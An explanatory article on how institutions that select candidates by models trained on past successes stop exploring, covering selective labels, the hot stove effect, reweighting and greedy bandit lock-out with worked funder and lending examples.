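# Loss of exploration when institutions defer to models trained on past successes

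## How institutions select by predicted success

Film studios, research funders, employers, venture capital investors and drug companies all have to choose among candidates long before anyone can tell how those candidates will turn out. Many now use statistical models that score new candidates by how closely they resemble past successes. These models can be a real improvement on human guesswork. But the institution then backs candidates that resemble its past successes, sees results only for those it backed, and trains the next model on those results. If a kind of candidate scored badly at the start, perhaps because the institution had hardly ever tried it, the institution may never find out that the score was wrong.

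A *selection model* scores candidates (people, proposals, films, compounds) by predicted success so that an institution can choose among them. To build one, analysts collect the features of past candidates and a recorded measure of each one's success, then use a statistical procedure to estimate how the features were related to success. The resulting formula scores new candidates from their features, and the institution selects those above a cut-off.

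Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built models like this from the records of a Fortune 500 company that was recruiting for business and data analytics jobs. Their past cases were 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017. The features included degrees, work history, referrals and demographics. Success meant that the company hired the person. The score estimated how likely an applicant was to get and accept a job if the company granted an interview, and the rule for granting one was simply

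s(X) > c

where X stands for the applicant's features, s(X) for the score, and c for the cost of an interview, which goes up when interview slots are scarce.

A lot hangs on the measure of success. "Hired" is convenient because the company records it for everyone it interviews, but it means only that the applicant met the company's own criteria, whatever those were, and took the offer. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the people hired. So a model trained on this measure predicts who will get through the interviews, and whether those people are also the best workers is a separate question. Other institutions have to settle for stand-ins too:

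| Institution | What it selects | What may count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Film studio | Scripts and film projects | Box-office and other revenue |
| Research funder | Proposals | A high score from reviewers, or well-cited papers later |
| Employer | Job applicants | Getting hired, or a good performance rating later |
| Venture capital investor | Start-up companies | A profitable sale or a stock-market listing |
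| Drug company | Genetic targets and compounds | A successful trial or an approved drug |

Film has the most openly advertised tools. The Cinelytic Group sells a model that forecasts revenue across 80 territories from the earliest stages of a film's development, according to Advanced Television's *The Cinelytic Group upgrades Cinelytic platform* (2026). TheWrap's *This AI Tool Promises to Analyze Film and TV Scripts* describes a start-up, Quilty, whose software analyzes a script and predicts how it would do in the market. In drug development, selection starts before there is any drug, with the choice of which gene to target. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies that choice. Li and colleagues point out that the selection problem in investing and research funding has the same form as in hiring. They add that people can behave like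 a selection model without having one, as academics do when they judge research by its author's university.

People may still make the final decision. Fortune (2020) explained that the Cinelytic system Warner Bros. signed up for in 2020 supplied revenue predictions and did not pick films from a pile of scripts, despite headlines about AI replacing artists. Algorithms also rarely make final hiring decisions. *Deference* matters more than who makes the final decision. It means following the model's ranking by default, so that the institution rarely tries what the model scores low. Deference can be nearly complete even when people make the final choice. The company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, so if a model had ranked the résumés and recruiters had followed its ranking, interviewers would have chosen only among the 5% that the model ranked highest.

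### Predicting well and deciding well

A model can predict well and still be a poor guide to decisions over a long period. Cinelytic puts its accuracy at over 88% for individual titles. A figure like that can be checked against box-office takings only for films that were made. It may be correct for those films and still give a studio no information about the scripts that everyone turned down.

Li and colleagues draw the distinction as one between static and dynamic prediction. In the static problem there is a fixed set of data, and the job is to predict the next outcome as accurately as possible. In the dynamic problem the institution chooses again and again, and each choice affects what data it will have next time. What it should care about is the total number of successes over all the rounds. (Mathematicians call the simplest version of this a *bandit problem*: a repeated choice among options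 of unknown value, where the chooser sees only the chosen option's result.)

*Exploitation* means choosing the option that current evidence favors, while *exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome. An institution has more reason to explore the longer it will be able to use what it learns. A funder in its last year should fund the highest-scoring proposals, but a funder with thirty years left has some reason to back a proposal that looks slightly worse today if the result could change its later funding decisions.

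Exploration means making choices that an institution can learn from, which are not necessarily long shots. Suppose a funder has made a thousand awards of some type and a tenth of them succeeded. The next award of that type will probably fail, but the funder will learn almost nothing from it. The funder could learn a good deal from an award of a type it has tried only twice, and that award might not be especially risky.

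### March and the hot stove

Concern about losing exploration predates machine learning. The field takes its vocabulary from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), by the Stanford organisation theorist James March. He used the two terms more broadly than the definitions above, with exploration including search, risk taking, experimentation and play, and exploitation including refinement, efficiency and execution. March argued that organisations that learn from experience drift towards exploitation without deciding to. Improving an existing product brings returns soon and fairly reliably to the people who did the work, whereas the returns from trying something new are less certain, take longer and often go to another part of the organisation. As an organisation gets better at what it already does, it has more reason to continue, and it can become very competent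 at an inferior activity.

March also built a simulation whose mechanism bears quite directly on selection models. In it, reality is a list of 30 facts, each +1 or −1. Fifty people hold beliefs about these facts, and the organisation's own beliefs are recorded in an official "code". In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, while the code shifts towards the beliefs of whichever people are currently more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not the code is right. Averaging over 80 runs, March found that organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members adopted the code slowly. The code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and fewer of them remain when members adopt its beliefs quickly.

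March then let the facts change, each with a 2% chance of flipping per period. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then decayed to chance. When each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different. March added that turnover works much less well if the organisation picks recruits who already agree with the code. A hiring model trained on an organisation's past hires could easily favour such recruits. The simulation shows that an organisation can run out of things to learn from even if nobody in it is biased or lazy, but because March made up the learning rules, it cannot show how large the effect is in any actual firm.

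March also argued that computers would make an organisation less likely to finish last, but might also make it less likely to finish first. If an organisation has one rival, raising its average performance always improves its chance of coming first. But if it has many rivals, the winner usually has an extreme result, so variability starts to matter more than the average. March suspected that better data and analysis would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their profitability. He gave no data for this argument. It is stronger for institutions that need to be the best, and a venture capital fund needs this much more than an employer filling its hundredth analyst post.

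Ten years later, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and March isolated a simpler mechanism. They called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one afterwards either. A learner who has a bad first experience with something avoids it. This does no harm if the experience was typical, but if it was bad luck, the learner never gets the further experience that would have corrected the impression. An undeserved good impression does get corrected, because the learner tries the option again. Errors of pessimism therefore last longer than errors of optimism, and new or risky options suffer most because they are the most likely to look worse at first than they are.

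Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that trying an option less often after a bad start is enough to produce biased beliefs, even if the learner never stops completely. He gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires a few from university B when it runs short. For a numerical example, suppose an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a learner begins by trying it twice. If those two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times. Otherwise, the learner tries it only once more.

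- After a lucky start averaging +1, the first two payoffs add up to 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the learner's estimate falls to 2/12, or about 0.17.
- After an unlucky start averaging −1, the first two payoffs add up to −2. One more payoff adds nothing on average, so the estimate recovers only to −2/3, or about −0.67.

Good and bad luck are equally likely, but bad luck has a lasting effect four times as large. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the average estimate across all learners is −0.141, and nearly 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. Every learner takes a plain average of all the payoffs they saw.

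More sophisticated learning helps only partly. A Bayesian learner, who starts from a sensible prior expectation and gives small samples less weight, has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that when payoffs are normally distributed, most such learners end up rating their option below that prior expectation if they sample more after a good start. The error in a plain average shrinks toward zero as sampling continues, but remains if sampling stops.

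There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. A 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, summarised on the research page *Hot Stove Effect*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later used less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but the managers could also have learned something true about debt.

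Avoiding what has gone badly is usually sensible. Denrell and March made clear that the remedies have a drawback. An organisation that adapts more slowly or remembers less will try more new things, but it will also take longer to give up things that don't work.

This theory was first developed to describe people and organisations. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, argue that a selection model also reduces variety inside the organisation. Twenty recruiters will have had different bad experiences, and at least one of them probably still likes university B, whereas a single model applies one estimate to every applicant. *In the News and Trending* (Balasubramanian, 2024) gives the example of a business choosing five people from 100 applications. The model does it in seconds, but may pass over an excellent candidate who does not fit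 its statistical pattern. These arguments are theoretical, and simulation results are more mixed. Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, found that machine learning can reduce how much exploring an organisation needs its people to do. Human adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but under some conditions they did harm. The variety that people bring is therefore not always useful, and much depends on how an organisation combines people and machine learning.

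### A funder with ten awards a year

In a hypothetical example, a research funder makes ten awards a year and receives two types of proposal. *Familiar* projects resemble those it has long funded, and 60 of its 200 past awards to them succeeded (30%). *Unfamiliar* projects use methods it has rarely funded, and 1 of its 5 past awards to them succeeded (20%).

The true success rate of unfamiliar projects is 40%, but the funder has no way to know this. It has the two records and a selection model trained on them, and it must make ten awards this year and ten more next year.

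Three mechanisms can keep the funder from discovering its mistake. First, the funder never sees how the proposals it rejected would have turned out, a gap that researchers call *selective labels*. Second, the funder may choose greedily, always taking the option with the highest current estimate and setting nothing aside for learning. Third, a forecast can alter the results it is supposed to predict. If researchers hear that unfamiliar proposals score badly, those with the best unfamiliar ideas may stop submitting them.

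## Missing outcomes: why a model never learns about what it rejects

The funder in the example above will run its selection model again next year, with slightly more data. The extra data can correct its mistake about unfamiliar proposals only if some of it comes from unfamiliar proposals. Whether any does depends on a loop with four steps:

1. The model scores every proposal. Familiar proposals get 30% and unfamiliar ones get 20%.
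2. The funder ranks the proposals and funds those above a cut-off. There are plenty of familiar proposals, so all ten awards go to them.
3. Some years later, the funder finds out how those ten projects went. The rejected proposals have no outcomes, because nobody did the work.
4. Analysts add the ten results to the records and retrain the model, which then scores the next batch.

On average three of the ten awards succeed, so the record for familiar projects becomes 63 out of 210, which is still 30%. After ten years it is about 90 out of 300, which gives a more precise estimate. The record for unfamiliar projects is still 1 out of 5, and that estimate will stay at half the true rate for as long as the funder supports only familiar projects.

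These gaps in the records are the selective labels mentioned earlier. A *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as one example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random.

Let X be a candidate's features, with D = 1 if the institution selected the candidate and Y = 1 if the candidate succeeds. The institution wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a candidate with those features would succeed. From its records it can estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of success among those it selected. The two can differ if the people selecting used information that was never recorded. If the institution has never selected anyone with features X, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) is undefined, and any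 score the model gives is an extrapolation from other kinds of candidate.

### Accuracy on the selected cases

The funder's model would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but the test, like Cinelytic's accuracy figure, would cover only the projects that went ahead.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023) state in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, as the records grow, a model's measured error rate approaches its error rate among the sort of cases that get selected. In general, this differs from its error rate among all candidates, even with unlimited data.

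In lending, a model's measured accuracy is usually too high, because accepted borrowers are the ones who looked safest. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked this using a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which researchers hardly ever get. They found that tests on previously accepted borrowers gave misleading results. A popular remedy, guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and training on the guesses, helped only modestly. The guesses usually come from a model trained on accepted applicants, so its errors can carry over. Correcting the evaluation helped more. Using a corrected estimate of accuracy to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%, though the correction relied on prior knowledge about how rejected applicants would have behaved.

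The same difficulty affects any attempt to show that an AI system would improve on human decisions. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

### Two kinds of applicant

Retraining can make a bad estimate worse, rather than just leaving it unchanged. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far as possible from the one that full data would produce. Most of their paper concerns populations that react to a model, which a later section covers, but the population in this proof never changes.

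Applicants come in two types, with 10% coded x = +1 and 90% coded x = −1. Every applicant would succeed if accepted.

The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B. An applicant's score is θx, and the institution accepts anyone with a score of at least 0. The predicted chance of success is σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a score into a probability. When θ is 0, the prediction is 50% for everyone. As θ rises, the prediction goes up for type +1 and down for type −1. Training picks the θ with the lowest average *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what happened.

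If the institution could see everyone's outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 throughout the allowed range, the loss rises with θ, and the best choice is θ = 0. The institution then accepts everyone, which is the right policy.

Now suppose the institution sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, and θ starts at 0.01. Type −1 applicants score −0.01, so the institution rejects them all. Everyone it accepts is of type +1, and they all succeed. The loss on these cases is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ all the way to B. If B is 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of success for type +1 applicants and 5% for type −1, although the true figure is 100% for both. The next round produces the same data, so θ stays at B.

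The example is deliberately extreme. With only one adjustable number, the model has to lower its rating of one type whenever it raises its rating of the other, which a more flexible model would not have to do. The proposition therefore shows how large the damage can be, but not how large it usually is. Still, the institution's own records would have shown no warning, because everyone it accepted had succeeded. It rejected nine-tenths of the applicants, all of whom would have succeeded too.

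### More data from the same cut-off

Collecting more data doesn't help if it all comes from above the same cut-off. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) illustrated this with a simulated bank, using American data on FICO credit scores and repayment. The bank makes money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It begins cautiously, lending only to people above some credit score. It then fits a standard statistical curve (a logistic regression) to the repayments it has seen, and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%.

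The researchers drew 10,000 scores for each starting threshold so that a shortage of data could not explain the results. When the bank started at a score of 650 or higher, the rule it learned was essentially useless. Lower starting thresholds could lead to nearly optimal lending. The fitted curve had only roughly the right shape, and a bank that has lent only to people with high scores has to guess how the curve continues at lower scores, even if it lends to another 10,000 people with high scores.

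Keeping old data doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues trained one model on the accepted cases from the latest round and another on those from the last three rounds. The two performed almost identically, and both differed considerably from the model that full data would have produced.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining can fail to reach the best rule. They call a retraining step *non-exploring* if the new rule accepts nobody whom the old rule rejected. Many common learning methods change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data, and rejecting a good candidate never shows up there as a mistake. Suppose the starting rule is stricter than the best one, and each step t has only a small probability δₜ of exploring. Then the probability that the institution is using the best rule at round T is at most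 the sum of the δs up to that point, so if they are all zero, the institution never reaches the best rule.

This proof does not cover every model. A model can sometimes reach a lower cut-off by extrapolating, and the extrapolation may be correct. Kozodoi and colleagues note that logistic regression needs no correction when selection depended only on recorded features. But the fitted curve must also have the right shape among the rejected candidates, which the cautious bank's curve lacked.

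### Why randomised rules learn better

If an institution knew every candidate's true chance of success, its best rule would be a plain cut-off. But it may not be able to find the right cut-off if it uses only cut-offs while it is learning. Kilbertus and colleagues show that it can find the best rule if it starts from what they call an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of candidate some chance of selection.

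The chance of accepting someone below the cut-off can be small, and selection doesn't have to be random, since accepting every nth candidate regardless of score would also work. In one tested version, the institution still accepts everyone above the cut-off and accepts people below it with a probability that shrinks as their scores fall.

In one of the simulations comparing exploring rules with plain cut-offs, the good candidates fell into two separate score ranges. The plain cut-off settled on the upper range and excluded the lower one, while the exploring rules found the best single cut-off.

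They then used records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, which include whether each person was rearrested within two years. Each rule decided whom to release and learned only from those it released. The plain cut-off did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules had a higher average payoff, even counting what they had lost by experimenting. One weakness of this test is that the researchers had to treat the Florida records as the complete truth, when those records probably suffered from selective labels too. (A later section covers randomised selection as a policy and what it costs.)

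### Reweighting by the chance of selection

An institution can't go back and randomise selections it has already made. It can try to get more out of the records it has, and the most common way is to give each selected case a weight of

1 / P(D = 1 | X),

one divided by the chance that a candidate with those features had of being selected. If a funder had funded half of its familiar proposals and one in twenty of its unfamiliar ones, each familiar award would count twice and each unfamiliar award twenty times. The weighted records would then resemble the whole pool of applicants.

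This weighting works only if every kind of candidate had some chance of selection. If the chance was zero, the formula divides by zero, and there is no award to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) calls this assumption "rarely reasonable" for selective labels, because the cases that everyone finds easy to reject never enter the data. Very small chances also cause problems. If unfamiliar proposals had a 1% chance, one lucky award would stand in for a hundred proposals.

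Valdrighi and colleagues included a more elaborate method of this family in their lending simulation, the *doubly robust estimator*, which combines reweighting with predictions of the missing outcomes. Under a strict cut-off, its losses became very high as retraining continued, probably because the rejected applicants had no chance of acceptance.

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded features account for who got selected. If an interviewer hires people for an unrecorded quality that also improves performance, those hires will tend to perform better than rejected applicants with the same recorded features, and reweighting by those features can't correct for the difference. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) warn in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations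 of those predictions.

Strict deference to a model removes one obstacle to reweighting but creates the other. When people choose, their decisions may depend on hidden factors that aren't in the file, but different people make different choices, so most kinds of candidate have some chance of being selected. When an institution strictly follows a model, selection depends only on a score calculated from the file, and everyone below the cut-off has no chance.

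### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

When several people screen candidates and cases reach them more or less at random, differences in their strictness can help fill in the missing outcomes. Some candidates similar to those a strict screener rejected will have gone to a lenient one, and the institution can observe the outcomes of any it accepted.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called *contraction*, which uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The analyst counts those the model rates riskiest as jailed, until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge, and then compares the results. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all of these defendants were in fact released.

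*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) makes this kind of comparison with data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and reduced crime, which in the New York results means failing to appear in court, by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of the model's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13.0 points more.

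That is strong evidence that the model ranked released defendants better than the judges did, and it also bears on the effects of rejecting more people. To estimate what would happen if the model released people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes from similar defendants who had been released. Their estimate of about a quarter less crime at the same release rate depends on that step, though they argue from several checks that hidden factors are unlikely to have distorted it much. An institution worried about lost exploration faces this harder question, because it wants to know about the candidates it turned away.

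Differences in leniency can also provide some evidence about rejected proposals. Suppose two programme officers at a funder each receive 100 similar proposals, assigned at random. The strict officer funds 20, of which 10 succeed. The lenient one funds 40, of which 16 succeed. If the lenient officer would fund everything the strict one would, the 20 extra awards brought 6 extra successes. So proposals that only the lenient officer would fund succeed about 30% of the time. Li and colleagues use screeners' leniency in a similar way in their hiring study, which a later section describes.

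The outcomes of the other 60 proposals remain unknown. Chen and colleagues work out when an analyst can apply a figure like the 30% to all candidates with the same recorded features. Roughly, the hidden traits that make screeners disagree about a candidate must be unrelated to that candidate's chance of success. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most purposes. The approach also requires screeners who disagree, so it stops working once both officers follow the same model and fund the same proposals.

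### Bounds on outcomes nobody saw

Without such assumptions, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. The lenient officer's 100 proposals include 16 known successes, 24 known failures and 60 unknowns. The success rate for the whole pool must therefore be between 16%, if all the unknowns would have failed, and 76%, if they would all have succeeded. The strict officer's records give a range of 10% to 90%, which doesn't narrow the first range. A funder that makes ten awards from 100 proposals and sees three successes can conclude only that the overall rate is between 3% and 93%.

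Chen and colleagues derive the tightest such bounds for any number of screeners and train models to do well in the worst case the bounds allow. More recent work still needs stronger assumptions to give more precise answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bounds when screeners may have used unrecorded information, and exact answers only if recorded features account for selection and every kind of candidate had a real chance of being selected.

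Valdrighi and colleagues account for the worst case when retraining a model. Accepted applicants enter the training data with their real outcomes. For each rejected applicant, the method uses a range for the chance of success and penalizes the model at least as heavily as the worst case in that range would. If the range is 0 to 100%, the safest prediction is 50%, because any confident prediction might be badly wrong.

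In the two-type example, when nothing is known about the rejected type, robust retraining sets θ to about 0.1 instead of B, and the predicted success rate for that type is 47% instead of nearly zero. But 47% is still just under the cut-off, so the institution would keep rejecting these applicants, though with less confidence, and would still see none of their outcomes.

Narrower ranges require an assumption about similar applicants, in this case that their chances of success differ by at most some amount L for each unit of difference between them. If L is 0.15 and accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 60% of the time, a rejected applicant two units away must have between a 30% and 90% chance of repaying. Each accepted applicant nearby can narrow the range further.

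The researchers tested this in their lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and credit scores that shifted in response to the model. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was about 16% to 24%. The robust model performed almost as well as one that saw every outcome, and ended up closer to it than any alternative did.

However, the researchers gave the method the correct value of L in the main runs. An institution that uses a strict cut-off can't learn L from its accepted cases, because populations that are identical above the cut-off can differ below it. It has to get the value from expert judgement or by accepting some people at random. The method tolerated errors in L. Setting it 50% too high or too low left the loss unchanged to three decimal places. When the researchers estimated L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287, nearly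 twice the true value, and the loss rose by only 0.001.

This approach suits lending because credit scores run along a single scale, so an applicant just below the cut-off closely resembles one just above it. But an unfamiliar research proposal may not resemble anything the funder has supported, in which case the range for its chance of success stays close to the initial 0 to 100%.

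## Why always choosing the best-looking option can get stuck

An institution can fill the gaps in its records only if it sometimes selects the kinds of candidate it has the least evidence about. The *greedy rule* makes no provision for this because it always chooses the option with the highest current estimate, whether that estimate is based on 5 awards or 200.

A bandit problem, where the chooser sees results only for the options it picks, shows what this costs. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and researchers still call the options *arms*.) In the simplest version, each option has a fixed success rate that the chooser does not know. Researchers score a way of choosing by its *regret*, the total success lost compared with always having chosen the best option. If μ* is the best option's success rate and μ(t) is the rate of the option chosen in round t, then

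Regret(T) = the sum of μ* − μ(t) over rounds t = 1 to T.

Some regret is unavoidable, because nobody can find the best option without trying others. If the chooser settles on the best option, average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With the best methods, total regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. If the chooser settles on an inferior option, total regret grows in proportion to T, which researchers call *linear regret* and count as failure.

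In the running example, unfamiliar projects are the funder's best option, with a true success rate of 40%. Suppose the true rate for familiar projects is 30%, as their record suggests. Each award to a familiar project then produces 0.1 fewer successes on average than an award to an unfamiliar one, so ten such awards a year mean one fewer success a year on average.

### How often bad luck becomes permanent

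The funder's record of one success in five unfamiliar projects was ordinary bad luck. If an option has a 40% success rate, the chance of no successes in five trials is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 0.259. The chance of at most one success is therefore about 34%. If a hundred funders each tried five unfamiliar projects, about 34 of them would estimate a success rate of 20% or lower and rank unfamiliar projects below familiar ones.

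Under the greedy rule, those 34 funders are in lock-out, meaning they will almost certainly never support an unfamiliar project again. Their estimate for unfamiliar projects can't change, so the ranking can reverse only if the estimate for familiar projects falls below it. With 60 successes in 200 awards already recorded, a hundred failures in a row would only bring that estimate down to 20%. If the true rate is 30%, the chance that the estimate ever falls that far is less than one in a billion.

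Across all hundred funders, the expected loss is 0.34 × 1, or 0.34 successes per funder per year, for as long as they follow the rule. That is a minimum, because a funder with a better start can still get stuck later. Suppose two of a funder's first five unfamiliar projects succeed. The estimate is then 40%, so all of the next ten awards go to unfamiliar projects. There is a 17% chance that at most two of those ten succeed. The record would then be 4 out of 15 or worse, and a funder following the greedy rule would drop unfamiliar projects. Counting every possible start, about 41% of the funders give up on the better option within a year.

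The opposite mistake, overestimating unfamiliar projects, usually gets corrected quickly. If such projects succeeded only 20% of the time but two of the first five happened to succeed, the funder would make ten more such awards, and there is a 68% chance that the results would bring its estimate below 30% within the year. This is the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect, and it occurs even when the funder makes no arithmetic errors.

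Starting with more evidence greatly reduces the risk. After 50 trials instead of five, the better option has only about a 5% chance of an observed success rate below 30%. The greedy rule is therefore most dangerous for kinds of candidate that an institution has tried only a handful of times, and much less dangerous for those it has tried often and then abandoned.

### Even a patient chooser may stop learning

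Economists first studied this problem in pricing, where every price a shop sets both earns money and tests demand. This work began with Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who chooses from a fixed set of prices and follows the best long-term plan, taking into account the value of learning, is certain to eventually learn the true demand. In general the answer is no, and a later economist named this failure to learn *incomplete learning*. The result depends on the seller valuing future profits less than present ones. Without such discounting, the corresponding best rule does lead to complete learning (*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, 2019).

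Harrison and colleagues studied short-sighted sellers, who pick whatever price looks most profitable for the next customer. In one of their examples, the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which one. On the first, the chance that a customer buys at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and on the second it is 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1.

Suppose the seller thinks the second curve has a two-thirds chance of being correct. Averaging the curves with those odds gives a 1 − 0.5p chance of a sale, so expected revenue is p(1 − 0.5p), which is highest when p is 1. The seller charges 1 and about half the customers buy. Both curves predict this, so the seller learns nothing and charges 1 again. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is correct and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller is losing 6% to 8% of revenue either way and will never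 find out. Harrison and colleagues also found two variants of this policy that keep the total expected loss below a fixed amount, however many customers arrive. A seller who avoids uninformative prices learns which curve is correct exponentially fast.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) extends the result to choices on a continuous scale, such as a budget. A decision-maker chooses an action x and sees an outcome α + βx plus noise. An action provides information about β only if it differs from the average of past actions, and the amount is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. A small change in beliefs leads to a small change in the action, which produces even less information, and so on until learning stops. Under fairly mild conditions, the decision-maker almost always ends up with a wrong value for β. The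 result applies to people who use rules of thumb and to automated systems, including AI agents that take over a recurring decision.

In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) find that the same problem remains even for decision-makers who plan ahead perfectly, however little they discount the future. Near the end, another experiment gives up little immediate reward, but the information it provides is worth even less. The result applies to a stable, linear world in which all information comes from the decision-maker's own actions, and they note that outside data or required experiments could change it. It also concerns learning the exact truth, and a slightly wrong estimate may do little harm.

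So an institution that has stopped exploring has not necessarily made a mistake. But the greedy rule stops without any comparison between the expected loss from another trial and the possible gain. From its records, the funder expects to lose 0.1 of a success by making one more unfamiliar award. If the true success rate is 40%, it would gain one more success every year by finding that out. A funder with thirty years ahead of it would need a very good reason to stop after five trials.

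### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when the greedy rule fails. In the paper's model, the chooser starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each of which assigns a success rate to every option. In every round, the chooser finds the world that best fits the results so far and picks the option that would be best in that world.

The rule can get stuck if the list contains a *decoy*. This is a possible world in which an inferior option would be the best one, and in which that option performs exactly as it does in reality. The funder has one:

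| | Familiar projects | Unfamiliar projects | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 30% | 40% | Unfamiliar |
| Decoy | 30% | 20% | Familiar |

A funder that supports only familiar projects will see a 30% success rate in both worlds, so it can't learn which world it is in by funding more of them.

A problem is *self-identifiable* if learning the exact success rate of any inferior option would be enough to prove that it is inferior. This holds exactly when reality has no decoy. For example, if the funder knew in advance that the two success rates added up to 70%, seeing 30% for familiar projects would show that unfamiliar ones succeed 40% of the time, even if the funder had never funded one.

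Slivkins and colleagues prove that in self-identifiable problems, the greedy rule's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the chooser starts with one trial of each option, there is some probability p that the rule picks the decoy's best option in every later round. Expected regret is then at least

p × (number of later rounds) × (gap between the best option and the decoy's best option),

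which grows in proportion to time.

The rule succeeds in a self-identifiable problem because each time it picks an inferior option, that option's average result gets closer to its true rate. Eventually, every world on the list with a different rate for that option fits the data worse than the true world does, so the best-fitting world must have that rate right. Self-identifiability means that the correct rate is enough to show that the option is inferior, so the rule stops choosing it.

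The chooser gets stuck if two chance events both happen. First, the opening trials of the other options give results close to those in the decoy world. Second, the average for the decoy's best option stays close to its true rate from then on. The decoy then fits best in every round, so the chooser never collects the results that would rule it out. The two events are independent and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen. For the funder, the first event was the one success in five, and the long record on familiar projects makes it almost certain that their average will stay near 30%.

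Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in nearly all cases of several standard bandit problems, including one that assumes only that similar options have similar success rates. They also argue that the greedy rule's successes are weak evidence in its favor, because in a self-identifiable problem any method will do well if it stops choosing options the data have already shown to be inferior.

"Some probability" can mean a very small one, however. Their general lower bound on p is e raised to the power −cK/Γ², where K is the number of options, c is an unspecified constant, and Γ measures how far the decoy is from the other worlds on the list. With two options, a Γ of 0.1 and c set to 1, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁷. At that probability, the loss would grow in proportion to time, but too slowly to matter. The true probability can be far higher than the bound, and in the funder's case it is at least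 34%. An institution therefore can't judge from the theorem alone whether to worry, and needs to check how few trials its low estimates rest on.

### When everyone explores a little

An institution could perhaps rely on its staff to explore for their own purposes. A programme officer who will make several awards has some reason to try an unfamiliar project early, because a success would guide the officer's later choices. Across many officers, this might produce enough exploration.

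*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that people can give up on the better option even when each person makes several choices and plans them perfectly. In the model, people take turns making a fixed number of choices between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone sees all past results but ignores the interests of those who come later. Trying either option carries a small penalty, and people can skip a turn. For any fixed number of choices per person, there is a positive probability that people give up on the better option after only a few trials, so expected regret grows in proportion to time. This holds whether people care about their total successes, about having at least one success, or about having no failures.

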